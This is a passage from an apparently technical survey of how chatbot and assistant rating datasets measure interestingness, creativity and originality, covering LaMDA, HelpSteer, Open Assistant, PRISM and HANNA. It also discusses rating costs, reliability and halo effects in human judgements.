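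score = 3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

Suppose that two safe candidates remain for the question about the salty sea, with these invented probabilities:

| Candidate | P(sensible) | P(specific) | P(interesting) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock answer | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 3.80 |
| Bank account comparison | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 3.85 |

The bank account comparison is 0.10 less likely to be sensible than the stock answer, which lowers its score by 0.30. It is also 0.35 more likely to be interesting, which raises its score by 0.35, so it wins by 0.05. At the same specificity, a gain of 0.3 in interestingness is needed to offset a loss of 0.1 in sensibleness. If the comparison's P(interesting) were 0.45, the two candidates would tie, and at 0.40 the stock answer would win.

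Sensibleness has even more influence than its weight of 3 suggests, because a reply has to be sensible to count as specific or interesting. If the predicted probabilities follow the gated labels, the same score can be written as

score = P(sensible) × [3 + a × (1 + b)]

where a is the probability that a sensible reply is also specific, and b is the probability that a specific reply is also interesting. For the bank account comparison, a is about 0.94 and b about 0.63, so the bracket comes to about 4.5. If someone corrected the false sentence and P(sensible) rose from 0.85 to 0.95, the score would rise by 0.45 instead of 0.30. The effective weight of sensibleness is therefore about 4.5. A reply with no chance of being sensible scores zero, even though the formula adds the criteria instead of multiplying them.

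Thoppilan and colleagues say only that tripling the weight of sensibleness worked well for all their metrics, and they don't report results for other weights. Later developers have combined attributes in many other ways.

The ratings also affected what LaMDA learned to write. The team used the model to score 2.5 million turns of dialogue from its pre-training data and kept 800,000 as safe, sensible, specific and interesting. They then fine-tuned LaMDA to imitate these replies, many of which were written by people. This kind of filter can teach a model to favour interesting replies that already exist in its data, but it does not reward replies for being more original than those.

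### Results for each criterion

Crowdworkers rated the models' test replies to the 1,477 conversations from the Meena study, again with five raters per reply and the three-vote rule. "After" in the table refers to the complete LaMDA system, which had also learned to use a search tool, a calculator and a translator. The last column gives the ratio of interesting replies to specific ones.

| Model size (parameters) | Sensible | Specific | Interesting | Interesting among specific |
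|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion, before | 76.6% | 46.5% | 10.8% | 23% |
| 8 billion, before | 79.1% | 46.5% | 11.3% | 24% |
| 137 billion, before | 80.2% | 49.8% | 15.8% | 32% |
| 2 billion, after | 81.8% | 74.8% | 23.4% | 31% |
| 8 billion, after | 88.0% | 77.4% | 22.2% | 29% |
| 137 billion, after | 92.3% | 79.0% | 25.7% | 33% |

Fine-tuning raised all three scores at every size. It affected interestingness more than scale did, since the smallest fine-tuned model scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the largest model without fine-tuning. Size made little difference to interestingness among the fine-tuned models. With 1,477 replies, each of their interestingness scores has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, so the data can't clearly rank the three fine-tuned models.

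The last column shows that about a third of the largest model's specific replies were interesting both before and after fine-tuning. If that share had stayed exactly the same, the rise in specificity alone would have lifted interestingness from 15.8% to 25.1%, close to the observed 25.7%. Most of the gain could therefore have come from more replies being specific enough to be rated for interestingness, even if specific replies were no more interesting on average than before.

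This share did rise for the smaller models. For the 2-billion-parameter model it went from 23% to 31%, and higher specificity accounts for only about half of that model's gain in interestingness. Training on interestingness may still have had an effect on the largest model, even though its share was stable. Many replies that became specific after fine-tuning would have been vague before, and without the interestingness ratings they might have been duller than the rest.

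Training the same model with and without the interestingness labels could settle this, but the paper reports no such comparison. After the largest model was trained on quality and safety, but before it learned to use tools, 92.8% of its replies were sensible, 77.1% specific and 23.2% interesting, so most of the improvement came before the tools. The earlier training combined all three quality ratings with the safety ratings, the new ranking rule and the filtered dialogues, and the results don't show how much each contributed.

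### Why beating crowdworkers means little

LaMDA's replies were rated interesting more often than replies that crowdworkers wrote for the same conversations. Thoppilan and colleagues warn that the crowdworkers' replies may be a weak baseline, because the workers had little training and no incentive to write especially good ones. They note that very interesting replies are hard to write for limited pay, so some workers may have submitted replies that others found dull.

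The instructions also asked these writers to make their replies safe, sensible, specific, interesting, informative and supported by sources, all at once. LaMDA had the further advantage of choosing among several candidates, using scores it had learned from crowdworkers' ratings, while the comparison used one reply from each person. The result shows that LaMDA could outscore hurried writers on this question, but not that it is more interesting than people who are trying to be interesting.

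The ratings are also uncertain. The LaMDA team did not examine patterns of disagreement among its crowdworkers and made only limited checks of their ratings against expert judgements. The Meena study had found lower agreement on specificity than on sensibleness, so agreement on interestingness might well have been lower still.

### A study without a gate

Before either Google project, researchers at Stanford and Facebook had asked people to rate a conversation's interestingness whether or not it made sense. In *What makes a good conversation?* (See et al., 2019), they tested 28 versions of a chatbot meant to get to know a stranger through small talk. Over 100 crowdworkers chatted with each version for six turns, then answered separate questions about eight properties, including interestingness, making sense, engagingness (how much they enjoyed talking to the chatbot) and how human the chatbot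 seemed. The interestingness question offered four answers, from "very boring" to "very interesting".

Some versions varied how often the chatbot used rare words. As it composed a reply, it scored each possible next word by

word score = log-probability + weight × rarity

The team calculated each word's rarity from log(R/c), where R is the number of replies in the dataset and c is the number that contain the word, then rescaled it to between 0 and 1. The weight on rarity favours unusual words when positive and common words when negative. When a user said they were studying law, the ordinary reply was "That sounds like a lot of fun!" With a weight of 7, the reply became "I majored in practising my spiritual full time philosophy test".

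The average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 4, were:

| Weight on rare words | Average rarity | Interesting | Makes sense | Engaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.11 | 2.38 | 3.33 | 2.43 |
| −4 | 0.15 | 2.64 | 3.56 | 2.78 |
| 0 | 0.18 | 2.96 | 3.68 | 2.89 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 3.00 | 3.63 | 2.99 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 3.06 | 3.50 | 2.96 |
| 8 | 0.40 | 2.55 | 2.91 | 2.40 |

As the weight rose from 0 to 6, interestingness rose slightly while the conversations made less sense. At a weight of 8, both ratings fell sharply. The chatbot that used the rarest words scored slightly higher on interestingness than the one that used the most common words (2.55 against 2.38), even though it made much less sense. That gap is small enough to be due to chance, but a gated question could not have detected it.

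The gains at weights of 4 and 6 are also too small to trust. Individual ratings varied by nearly a full point, so an average over about 100 people has a standard error of roughly 0.09. See and colleagues therefore asked new raters to read two conversations side by side and choose the more interesting speaker. The raters chose the chatbot with a weight of 4 over the ordinary one in 75.5% of comparisons, and the chatbot with a weight of 6 in 84.1%. Each figure comes from about 300 judgements.

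The team gives two explanations for the different results. People may have different ideas of what counts as "a little interesting", and those who chatted with the bot may have been rating the small-talk exercise rather than the bot. Asking raters to choose between two speakers avoids both problems. However, the test changed the raters' role besides the format, because the new raters read other people's conversations instead of taking part.

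The raters' reasons also show how loosely people use the word "interesting". For each of the three chatbots tested this way, the most common reason for preferring it was that it gave more information. Using more rare words made the speakers more interesting, apparently because the conversations then contained more facts and detail. The study is therefore good evidence that raters can notice a change in interestingness, but weak evidence that they were responding to originality.

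### Later use of the interestingness question

A separate score has no effect if the system never uses it. An early example is the chatbot described in *Viola* (2021), which competed in Amazon's Alexa Prize. A scoring tool estimated separate probabilities that a reply was on topic, comprehensible, interesting, engaging or erroneous. The team used only the probability of error to choose replies, because they had been advised that it best matched people's overall judgement.

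Researchers have also disagreed about whether interestingness is a kind of quality. *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) classes specificity as quality but interestingness as preference, meaning a person's own attitude to a reply. Both ratings come from the person who took part in the conversation. On this view, LaMDA's three-vote rule discards real differences in preference, because a reply that two of five raters find interesting gets the same label as one that none do.

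*Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) takes its human evaluation questions from Lee and colleagues, including separate ones for sensibleness, specificity and interestingness. The interestingness question asks people to mark replies that were "particularly interesting or boring". A mark could therefore be praise or criticism, unless the form records which one the person meant.

Other recent evaluations combine interestingness with something else or leave it out. In *BoK* (2025), four graduate students compared chatbots on several criteria, including whether replies were more "engaging or interesting". *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (2025) has a curiosity criterion, but it covers whether the chatbot explores a topic further or encourages deeper discussion, so a chatbot could satisfy it by asking predictable questions. In *STREAM* (2026), 53 annotators took part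 in scoring 1,431 conversations from 1 to 10 on coherence, informativeness, naturalness, diversity, flexibility and overall quality, with no separate score for interestingness.

Researchers still use gated questions, but they don't always count missing answers as "no" the way LaMDA did. *LLM-Rubric* (2025) first asked judges screening questions about artificially generated conversations and skipped the remaining questions if a conversation failed. The researchers excluded those conversations from their training data, leaving 741 of the 750 examples. Leaving an answer blank loses the same information as counting it as "no", but it doesn't teach a model that a flawed reply was also boring.

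## Originality labels in datasets for assistants and creative writing

LaMDA's raters judged open-ended conversation, where almost any reply can be more or less interesting. General assistants also summarise documents, look up facts and sort text into categories, and for many of these tasks an original answer is no better than an ordinary one. The teams that built rating datasets for assistants therefore had to decide whether to ask about originality. Some left it out, and others asked a question that covers only part of it or mixes it with something else.

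### Six datasets compared

*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes Open Assistant, in which more than 13,500 volunteers wrote and rated conversations in 35 languages, playing both the user and the assistant. NVIDIA instead paid contractors to score model answers for HelpSteer and its successor, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024). GPT-4 gave all the scores for *UltraFeedback* (2023).

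The other two datasets had narrower aims. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to study how people's preferences differ, especially on moral and political topics. In *Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics*, Chhun, Colombo and colleagues (2022) built HANNA, a set of short stories by people and by ten story-writing systems.

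| Dataset | Raters | Responses with attribute scores | Scale | Attributes | Originality? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Assistant | Volunteers | 69,614 assistant replies | 5 points | Quality, creativity, humour, helpfulness, violence, rudeness | Mostly, under "creativity" |
| HelpSteer | About 200 US contractors | 37,120 | 0–4 | Helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity | No |
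| HelpSteer2 | About 1,000 US contractors | 21,362 | 0–4 | Same five | No |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 255,864 | 1–5 | Instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness | No |
| PRISM | Paid participants | One in each of 8,011 conversations | 1–100 slider | Values, fluency, factuality, safety, diversity, creativity, helpfulness | Partly, under "creativity" |
| HANNA | Paid crowdworkers | 1,056 stories | 1–5 | Relevance, coherence, empathy, surprise, engagement, complexity | Partly, under "surprise" |

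### The creativity scale in Open Assistant

Open Assistant's volunteers rated messages on several scales, including one from "ordinary" to "creative". For an assistant's reply, the guidelines phrased the question as "is the reply straightforward, or does it contain a unique approach to a problem?" Although "creative" can also imply quality, this is close to a question about originality alone, because a unique approach can still fail.

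The volunteers used the same scale for users' prompts, but there they had to consider how unlikely anyone was to ask the question, whether it needed creative thinking, and whether it came with lots of context. A long, detailed request for help with a tax form could therefore count as creative. An average over all messages combines scores that mean different things.

Under the guidelines, volunteers had to rate every criterion unless spam or inappropriate content made that impossible. They could not mark creativity as irrelevant to a prompt. They were also supposed to skip a reply if they couldn't tell whether it was accurate. This may have kept some of the more original replies out of the dataset, since unfamiliar claims take longer to check than textbook ones.

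Wang and colleagues calculated these statistics for the replies after converting the scores to a scale from 0 to 4:

| Rating | Mean | Standard deviation | Correlation with quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2.57 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Creativity | 1.58 | 1.06 | 0.34 |
| Humour | 0.72 | 0.85 | −0.10 |

Quality here means how well a reply followed the project's guidelines, with factual accuracy and helpfulness first. Creativity scores varied at least as much as quality scores, so the volunteers did not give every reply the same creativity score. The correlation between the two scores was 0.34, which means they share about 12% of their variance.

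Kilcher and colleagues trained their reward models on separate rankings, in which volunteers ordered the replies to each prompt from best to worst, rather than on the creativity scores. A unique approach could therefore affect the reward only by changing a reply's rank, and the ranking instructions again put accuracy and helpfulness first.

### Why HelpSteer has no creativity score

NVIDIA's team chose HelpSteer's attributes partly based on the faults of a model they had trained on Open Assistant. The model's answers were largely helpful, but some were inaccurate, incoherent, oversimplified or too wordy. HelpSteer's raters scored an attribute for each of these faults alongside helpfulness. The model was also weak at rewriting, summarising, classifying, extracting information and answering questions about a supplied text, so the team collected extra prompts for these tasks, few of which leave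 much room for originality.

The guidelines define correctness as getting the facts right and covering everything the prompt requires. A coherent response is clear, consistent and free of repetition. Complexity ranges from language a child could follow to text only an expert could have written, and verbosity ranges from concise to long-winded. Wang and colleagues considered correctness and coherence essential to users' trust in every task. They added complexity because people tend to trust experts, and verbosity because earlier studies found that people often prefer longer answers.

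Complexity and verbosity differ from the other attributes because a higher score isn't necessarily better. The raters judged verbosity relative to the prompt, so two answers of the same length could get different scores. Raters could score originality in a similar way, by placing an answer on a scale from "what nearly anyone would write" to "unlike anything I would expect here" without deciding whether its position on the scale is good.

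The team omitted creativity because, as mentioned earlier, it helps only in some settings. In support, they argued that the low averages and weak correlations in the Open Assistant data showed that creativity and humour explain little of what makes a response helpful. The first point is reasonable for a dataset with so many summaries and classification tasks, but the figures add little to it.

HelpSteer's own attributes would fail the same test:

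| Attribute | Mean | Correlation with quality or helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Creativity (Open Assistant) | 1.58 | 0.34 |
| Verbosity (HelpSteer) | 1.53 | 0.26 |
| Complexity (HelpSteer) | 1.44 | 0.24 |
| Verbosity (HelpSteer2) | 2.00 | 0.06 |
| Complexity (HelpSteer2) | 1.70 | 0.18 |

The comparison is rough because the prompts and raters differed. Still, the team kept the complexity and verbosity labels, which had lower averages and weaker correlations than creativity. Their experiments suggest that a label can be useful for training even when it is only weakly related to overall helpfulness. Their model scored 7.54 out of 10 on MT Bench, a test of helpfulness that GPT-4 marks. The score fell to 7.12 when they trained the model without the complexity scores, and to 7.07 without the verbosity scores.

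A low average creativity score also doesn't affect how well creativity predicts quality. Adding one point to every creativity score would raise the mean to 2.58 but leave the correlation at 0.34.

### Other explanations for the weak correlation

Creativity might matter a great deal for a few prompts and hardly at all for the rest. Suppose a share s of the prompts call for creativity. If the scores have the same averages and spreads in both groups, the overall correlation is a weighted average:

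overall correlation = s × (correlation on creative prompts) + (1 − s) × (correlation on other prompts)

Each of these invented cases gives the correlation found in Open Assistant:

| Share of creative prompts | Correlation on creative prompts | Correlation on other prompts | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 55% | 0.70 | −0.10 | 0.34 |
| Any | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

In the second case, creativity strongly predicts quality for just over half of the prompts and slightly harms it for the others. A developer would want a creativity score there and would use it differently for the two groups. Wang and colleagues give only the overall correlation, which can't distinguish these cases. Separate correlations for stories, advice and factual questions would be more informative.

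Noisy ratings could also have weakened the correlation. The reliability of a score is the share of its variation that reflects real differences between responses, as opposed to chance differences between raters. If raters' errors on the two scales are unrelated, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of creativity × reliability of quality)

If both measures had a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.68 would appear as 0.34. A halo effect would have made the observed correlation stronger instead.

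The low correlation can count in favour of a separate label, because a score that nearly always agrees with another adds little information. HelpSteer2's helpfulness and correctness scores, for example, correlate at 0.94, possibly because of a halo effect. But random numbers would also correlate weakly with quality, so showing that the creativity score carries separate information would also require evidence that different volunteers tended to find the same replies creative.

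### What the other datasets ask instead

GPT-4 scored each UltraFeedback response on four criteria, none of which is originality. Interestingness appears only in the dataset's helpfulness principle, an instruction for assistants to make their content "interesting, engaging, educational", as well as accurate and relevant. Originality can still affect the instruction-following score if the user asks for it. For example, if the user requests "a metaphor nobody has used before", a response with a familiar metaphor doesn't follow the instruction. When the user doesn't ask for originality, an original metaphor and a familiar one can get the same score.

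Researchers often reduce the four scores further. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) averages them. *E-Scores for (In)Correctness Assessment of Generative Model Outputs* (2025) counts a response as correct if it scores at least 4 on both helpfulness and instruction-following. In a separate test, it instead requires a 5 on both honesty and truthfulness.

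PRISM has ratings for creativity and diversity, but neither quite measures originality. For creativity, participants judged whether a response "was creative and inspiring", which makes it unclear how to rate an odd but uninspiring answer or an inspiring cliché. For diversity, they judged whether a response summarised several viewpoints or worldviews. A routine list of arguments for and against nuclear power would score well on this. The diversity rating also doesn't measure whether the model gives varied answers to the same prompt.

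PRISM's participants first gave each response a general score. After the conversation, they rated the attributes of only their highest-scored response to their opening message. Suppose a participant sees both of the earlier answers about the salty sea and prefers the stock one. The dataset would record how creative the stock answer seemed but not that the bank account comparison was more creative. Researchers therefore can't use these ratings to form pairs in which one response is better and the other more original.

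Participants did say how much each attribute had influenced their choice:

| Attribute | How well the chosen response did | Importance to the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 81.5 | 82.5 |
| Diversity | 68.7 | 66.0 |
| Creativity | 63.7 | 62.1 |

Creativity ranked last in importance among the seven attributes. This may partly reflect the design, since the models were told to answer in 50 words or fewer and most of the conversations were about values or controversial topics. Kirk and colleagues had also asked participants beforehand how important each attribute was to them in general. Those answers correlated only weakly with the later ratings, so asking people whether they value creativity is a poor substitute for having them rate actual responses.

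HANNA's raters scored "how surprising the end of the story was". Chhun and colleagues derived this criterion from research on unexpectedness and novelty, but it covers only the ending. A story narrated by a lighthouse could have a highly original premise and a predictable ending. An inexperienced reader may also be surprised when a story turns out to be a dream, even though that ending is a very old one.

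Later researchers have interpreted HANNA's criteria in different ways. *OpeNLGauge* (2025) describes surprise as covering the unexpectedness and originality of the ending, but gives its own evaluators HANNA's definition, which mentions only surprise. *What Makes a Good Story and How Can We Measure It?* (2024), a survey of story evaluation, lists HANNA's engagement ratings, in which crowdworkers scored how much a story engaged them, as "interestingness", and its complexity ratings as "informativeness". The survey's table of story datasets covers 13 aspects, including style, surprise and interestingness, but not originality.

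*Steering Readerly Dynamics* (2026) still uses HANNA's six criteria. The language model Claude Opus 5 scores story continuations on all six in one prompt and gives a sentence of evidence for each score. The creativity scores in WritingPreferenceBench (2025) are closer to a separate originality rating.

### When an originality question makes sense

Originality is worth rating when a prompt has many good answers that differ in more than wording. A request for a story about a lighthouse keeper could have thousands of very different good answers, and a reader can sensibly judge which of them is less predictable. But if someone asks for the boiling point of water at sea level, any answer other than 100°C would be original and wrong.

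Many prompts fall between these extremes. The reason the sea is salty is settled, but there are many ways to explain it, and the bank account comparison is original only as an explanation. A rater who thinks about the facts might say that originality doesn't apply, while one who thinks about the presentation might give a high score. A form could avoid this disagreement by asking specifically about the explanation or approach, as Open Assistant's guidelines did for replies.

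The right level of originality also depends on what the user wants. When PRISM's survey asked participants to write instructions for an ideal AI model, one participant included "Don't be creative unless I ask you to". For that person, an original answer to an ordinary question would be a fault. This is another reason to record originality as a neutral description.

HANNA avoids unsuitable prompts by including only stories, and HelpSteer has no creativity rating. Open Assistant's volunteers had to rate creativity even when the prompt was unsuitable, which makes the average hard to interpret. If 60% of the replies had scored 1 for creativity because their prompts allowed nothing else, the remaining replies would have to average 2.44 to produce the overall mean of 1.58. The dataset would then contain many fairly creative replies, despite its low average.

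PRISM's participants could mark any attribute as not applicable. At least one of the seven ratings of the chosen response is missing in 1,824 of the 8,011 conversations (23%). If participants had been required to rate every attribute, many of these gaps would presumably have become low or middling scores.

A reward model can learn from incomplete ratings. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, describe the usual way to train a model that predicts several attributes, which is to reduce the squared difference between its predictions and the raters' scores. To allow for gaps, a developer can multiply each attribute's error by a switch m:

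error = sum over attributes of m × (predicted score − rater's score)²

The switch is 1 when the rater gave a score and 0 when they chose "not applicable", so a missing originality score has no effect on training. In LaMDA's data, by contrast, unasked questions counted as "no".

This solves only half of the problem, because the trained model will still predict an originality score for every answer, even on prompts where raters would have declined to give one. The developer also needs a rule for when to ignore the prediction. Raters could decide whether a prompt leaves room for originality before they see any answers. All the answers to a prompt would then share one decision, and a rater couldn't choose "not applicable" simply because an answer was dull.

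### What the ratings cost

Zhang and colleagues regard the shortage of good data as the main weakness of reward models that predict several attributes. In their view, scores from people are reliable but hard to collect on a large scale, and scores from language models are easy to collect but worse. The teams that used human raters report these efforts:

| Dataset | Raters per response | Reported effort or pay |
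|---|---|---|
| Open Assistant | Usually 3 | Unpaid volunteers |
| HelpSteer | 1 | Entry test of 35 responses, then at least two reviews of each annotation |
| HelpSteer2 | At least 3, on average 3.41 | About half of all annotations discarded |
| PRISM | 1 | 70 minutes per person at £9 an hour |
| HANNA | 3 | About 90 to 120 seconds and $0.28 per story |

HANNA collected three ratings for each of its 1,056 stories. That makes 3,168 tasks, which would cost about $887 in pay. Each task produced six scores, so each score cost less than five cents. A seventh question, about originality, would probably add little to the cost, because most of a rater's time goes to reading the story.

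Getting a reliable answer costs much more. Chhun and colleagues measured the reliability of the average of three ratings. It was 0.56 for complexity and 0.46 for engagement, but only 0.28 for surprise, the lowest of the six criteria. The standard formula for the reliability of an average of n ratings is

reliability = n × s / (1 + (n − 1) × s)

where s is the reliability of one person's rating. For surprise, s works out at about 0.11. Reaching a reliability of 0.7 would take about 18 raters per story and cost around $5,300, while six raters would be enough for complexity. Judgements of originality might be easier or harder to agree on than judgements of a surprising ending, but a budget based on three raters could easily be too small.

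Better instructions can reduce the number of raters needed. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement in the first round was 0.47 for helpfulness and 0.17 for coherence. It rose to 0.71 and 0.39 after the team clarified difficult cases, removed unreliable annotators and kept only the three most similar sets of scores for each response. Some of that increase is automatic, because dropping the scores that disagree most always raises agreement.

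The annotators also scored the two responses to each prompt one after the other, which helped them use the scale consistently. HANNA's raters similarly saw a human story next to the one they were scoring. Such comparisons would be especially useful for rating originality. GPT-4 had slightly more to compare in UltraFeedback, where it saw four responses at once. Adding an originality criterion to UltraFeedback would take one more prompt template and about 64,000 more requests to the model, but no human time.

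HelpSteer2's filter for annotator disagreement would be risky for originality labels. The team removed about 10% of the samples because annotators' helpfulness scores for a response differed by more than two points, though they acknowledged that such differences can come from personal taste as well as from mistakes. The filter would remove the kind of unusual story that delights one reader and irritates another, so a developer who used the same filter could lose some of the most original answers before anyone had used their originality scores.

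## Halo effects in human ratings on several criteria

A rater asked to score originality may only be recording how much they liked the answer. This is an example of the halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression, or their score on one criterion, shifts their scores on the others. Psychologists have studied it for over a century, mostly in ratings of people. It is much easier to produce in an experiment than to measure in an existing set of ratings.

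### How psychologists found the effect

The psychologist Thorndike (1920) named the effect, although Saal (1980) traces references to it back to 1909. Thorndike studied the ratings that army officers received from their superiors, who were instructed to score physical qualities, intelligence, leadership and character independently. He concluded that the superiors had thought of each man as generally rather good or rather inferior, and had let that feeling influence every score. *Procedures in employment psychology*, a textbook, reports his figures for one judge who rated 137 aviation cadets. This judge's scores for intelligence had correlations of 0.51 with those for physique, 0.58 with those for leadership and 0.64 with those for character.

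These figures look suspicious, but they don't show how much of the correlation came from the judge, because clever cadets may really have been better leaders. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, argue that such a correlation can't prove that a halo effect exists at all. Two ratings can also rise together because raters have different tastes. A science fiction fan might look for an inventive premise when judging both originality and quality, while a poetry reader might look for fresh imagery in both cases. Each rater's two scores would then be similar even though neither had influenced the other.

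In an experiment, Nisbett and Wilson showed 118 students a seven-minute interview with a Belgian instructor who spoke English with a marked accent. Half saw him act warm and enthusiastic, and the other half saw him act cold and distrustful. On an 8-point scale, the students' average liking for him was 5.48 in the warm version and 3.18 in the cold one. Most students who saw the warm version found his appearance appealing, while most who saw the cold version found it irritating. Ratings of his mannerisms and accent shifted in the same direction.

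The instructor might simply have smiled more in the warm interview. To check, the researchers showed both versions without sound to 34 other students, who rated his appearance and mannerisms almost the same in each. Without sound, they could not rate his accent. The students in the main experiment didn't notice the effect. Most of those asked said that their liking for the instructor had not changed their ratings of his features. Those who saw the cold version believed instead that his irritating features had made them like him less. Asking raters whether they kept originality and quality apart is therefore a poor check.

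### A simple model of halo

Let N be a response's true novelty and Q its true quality, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across all responses. Suppose that the two are unrelated and that the rater judges quality accurately but lets it affect the novelty score:

reported novelty = N + hQ

The number h is the strength of the halo. At h = 0.5, a response that is one standard deviation better gets a novelty score half a point higher, even if it is no more novel. The covariance of reported novelty with quality is h, and the variance of reported novelty is 1 + h², so the two ratings correlate at

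correlation = h / √(1 + h²)

In the table, the stock answer about the salty sea has N = −1 and Q = 1, and the bank account comparison has N = 1 and Q = −1.

| h | Correlation between the ratings | Reported novelty, stock answer | Reported novelty, bank account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 1 | −1 |

At h = 1 the rater can no longer tell which answer is more original, and above that the textbook explanation scores higher for originality. The halo effect distorts originality ratings most in pairs like this one, where one answer is better and the other is more original. These are also the pairs for which a developer most needs a separate originality label.

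### Why a correlation cannot reveal the halo

The table works backwards only if novelty and quality are truly unrelated. If their true correlation is ρ, the ratings correlate at

correlation = (ρ + h) / √(1 + h² + 2hρ)

Each of these combinations produces the same 0.45:

| True correlation ρ | Halo h | Correlation between the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
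| −0.50 | 0.93 | 0.45 |

The raters in the top row have no halo, while the halo among those in the bottom row makes a real trade-off look like a positive correlation. An observed correlation of zero is no safer to take at face value, since it would also appear if ρ were −0.5 and h were 0.5.

Random error can mask a positive halo by lowering the observed correlation between two criteria. Suppose that a halo raises a true correlation of 0.70 to 0.81, and that both ratings have a reliability of 0.6. The observed correlation would be only 0.49, lower than the true one. Researchers have reported such cases as "negative halo". *An Examination of Negative Halo Error in Ratings* reanalyses two datasets and supports the explanation that these cases can be ordinary positive halo masked by inaccurate ratings.

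A developer might try to remove the halo by subtracting the part of the novelty score that the quality score predicts. This works if the true correlation, ρ, is zero. Otherwise it also removes the real relationship between novelty and quality, leaving N − ρQ. If ρ is −0.5, the "corrected" score is N + 0.5Q, which has a halo of 0.5 even if the raters had none.

Laboratory studies can avoid the problem by using material whose true correlations are known. In *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, people rated sets of videotapes in which the true correlations varied widely. Only extreme differences between the sets reliably changed the correlations in the ratings. Solomonson and Lance (1997), in *Examination of the relationship between true halo and halo error*, found no relationship between the true correlations and the amount of correlation that raters added, which gives some support for treating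 ρ and h as separate quantities. The two are still hard to separate outside the laboratory. Balzer and Sulsky (1992), in *Halo and Performance Appraisal Research*, complain that psychologists don't even agree on a definition of halo, and *Nature and consequences of halo error* calls for a moratorium on using halo measures as outcomes in applied research.

### The correlation of 0.94 in HelpSteer2

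Helpfulness and correctness scores correlate at 0.94 in HelpSteer2, up from 0.85 in the original HelpSteer. Wang and colleagues suggest that newer models write coherently nearly all the time (the average coherence score was 3.64 out of 4), so accuracy is now what mainly separates helpful answers from unhelpful ones. This explanation does not require a halo effect.

That is plausible, and other causes unrelated to a halo effect may have contributed. HelpSteer2's responses came from a wider range of models, and the standard deviations of both scores rose from about 1.0 to 1.27. A wider range of quality tends to strengthen a correlation. The guidelines also define correctness to include completeness, which is a large part of helpfulness. Pooling several annotators' scores removed some random error too.

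But the same annotators gave both scores, and in the model, the h needed to produce a correlation of 0.94 depends heavily on the true correlation, which is unknown. An h of 0.34 is enough if the true correlation is 0.90, but h has to be 0.90 if the true correlation is 0.80.

The much weaker correlations of helpfulness with complexity and verbosity don't show that the annotators were free of halo effects. A higher score on either scale is neither better nor worse, so a favourable impression wouldn't push the score in a particular direction. For coherence, higher is better, and it correlated with helpfulness at 0.50, but its scores were bunched near the top and varied little.

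Agreement between annotators also suggests that their errors on helpfulness and correctness were related. After filtering, agreement was about 0.79 for both criteria. If that is the reliability of one person's score, an average of three scores has a reliability of about 0.92. With unrelated errors, the two averages could not correlate above 0.92 even if helpfulness and correctness were the same thing, but the observed correlation was 0.94. The difference is too small to rely on, and shared errors needn't come from a halo. An annotator who misses a false claim will score both correctness and helpfulness too high, because a false claim also makes a response less helpful.

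NVIDIA's team could use its existing scores to check whether an annotator's helpfulness score matches their own correctness score more closely than it matches another annotator's correctness score for the same response. A large gap would mean that much of the 0.94 correlation comes from personal impressions. A stronger test would be to alter the responses. If a response is rewritten to answer the wrong question using only true statements, its helpfulness score should fall, but a score for factual accuracy alone should not.

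### Correct answers to the wrong question

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers to check responses to three kinds of request (news summaries, product descriptions and how-to questions) for ten types of error. Some responses were distractors, which a model had written for a different prompt. The crowdworkers rightly marked these as less relevant. But they also marked them more often as factually wrong and as contradicting themselves, although neither fault depends on the prompt. They did so despite instructions that a correct but irrelevant response should still pass on factuality.

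The team then varied how confident the responses sounded. They told the models to write either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable, and hid this instruction from the crowdworkers. The researchers checked a sample of the responses for errors themselves. Leaving out responses in which the model refused to answer, these shares contained a factual error:

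| Style | According to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction on style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers had the order backwards. They caught at most about 57% of the faulty cautious responses and 9% of the faulty assertive ones, and fewer if some of the responses they marked were correct. Telling the models to use complex language made much less difference to the crowdworkers, who found errors in 4.4% of the complex responses and 5.1% of the simple ones.

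The researchers' own rates are rough, because they checked only about 60 responses in each style and knew what they were testing. The difference between 12.5% and 24.6% may come from as few as 6 and 14 faulty responses. The crowdworkers' leniency towards assertive text is harder to dismiss. They marked fewer errors in it than in cautious text, although the researchers found no sign that it contained fewer.

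Raters find fewer factual errors in assertive writing, possibly because it lacks the hedges that would show them where to look for mistakes, rather than because of their overall impression of it. Either way, a developer's score for factual errors partly measures tone.

### Rating five criteria at once

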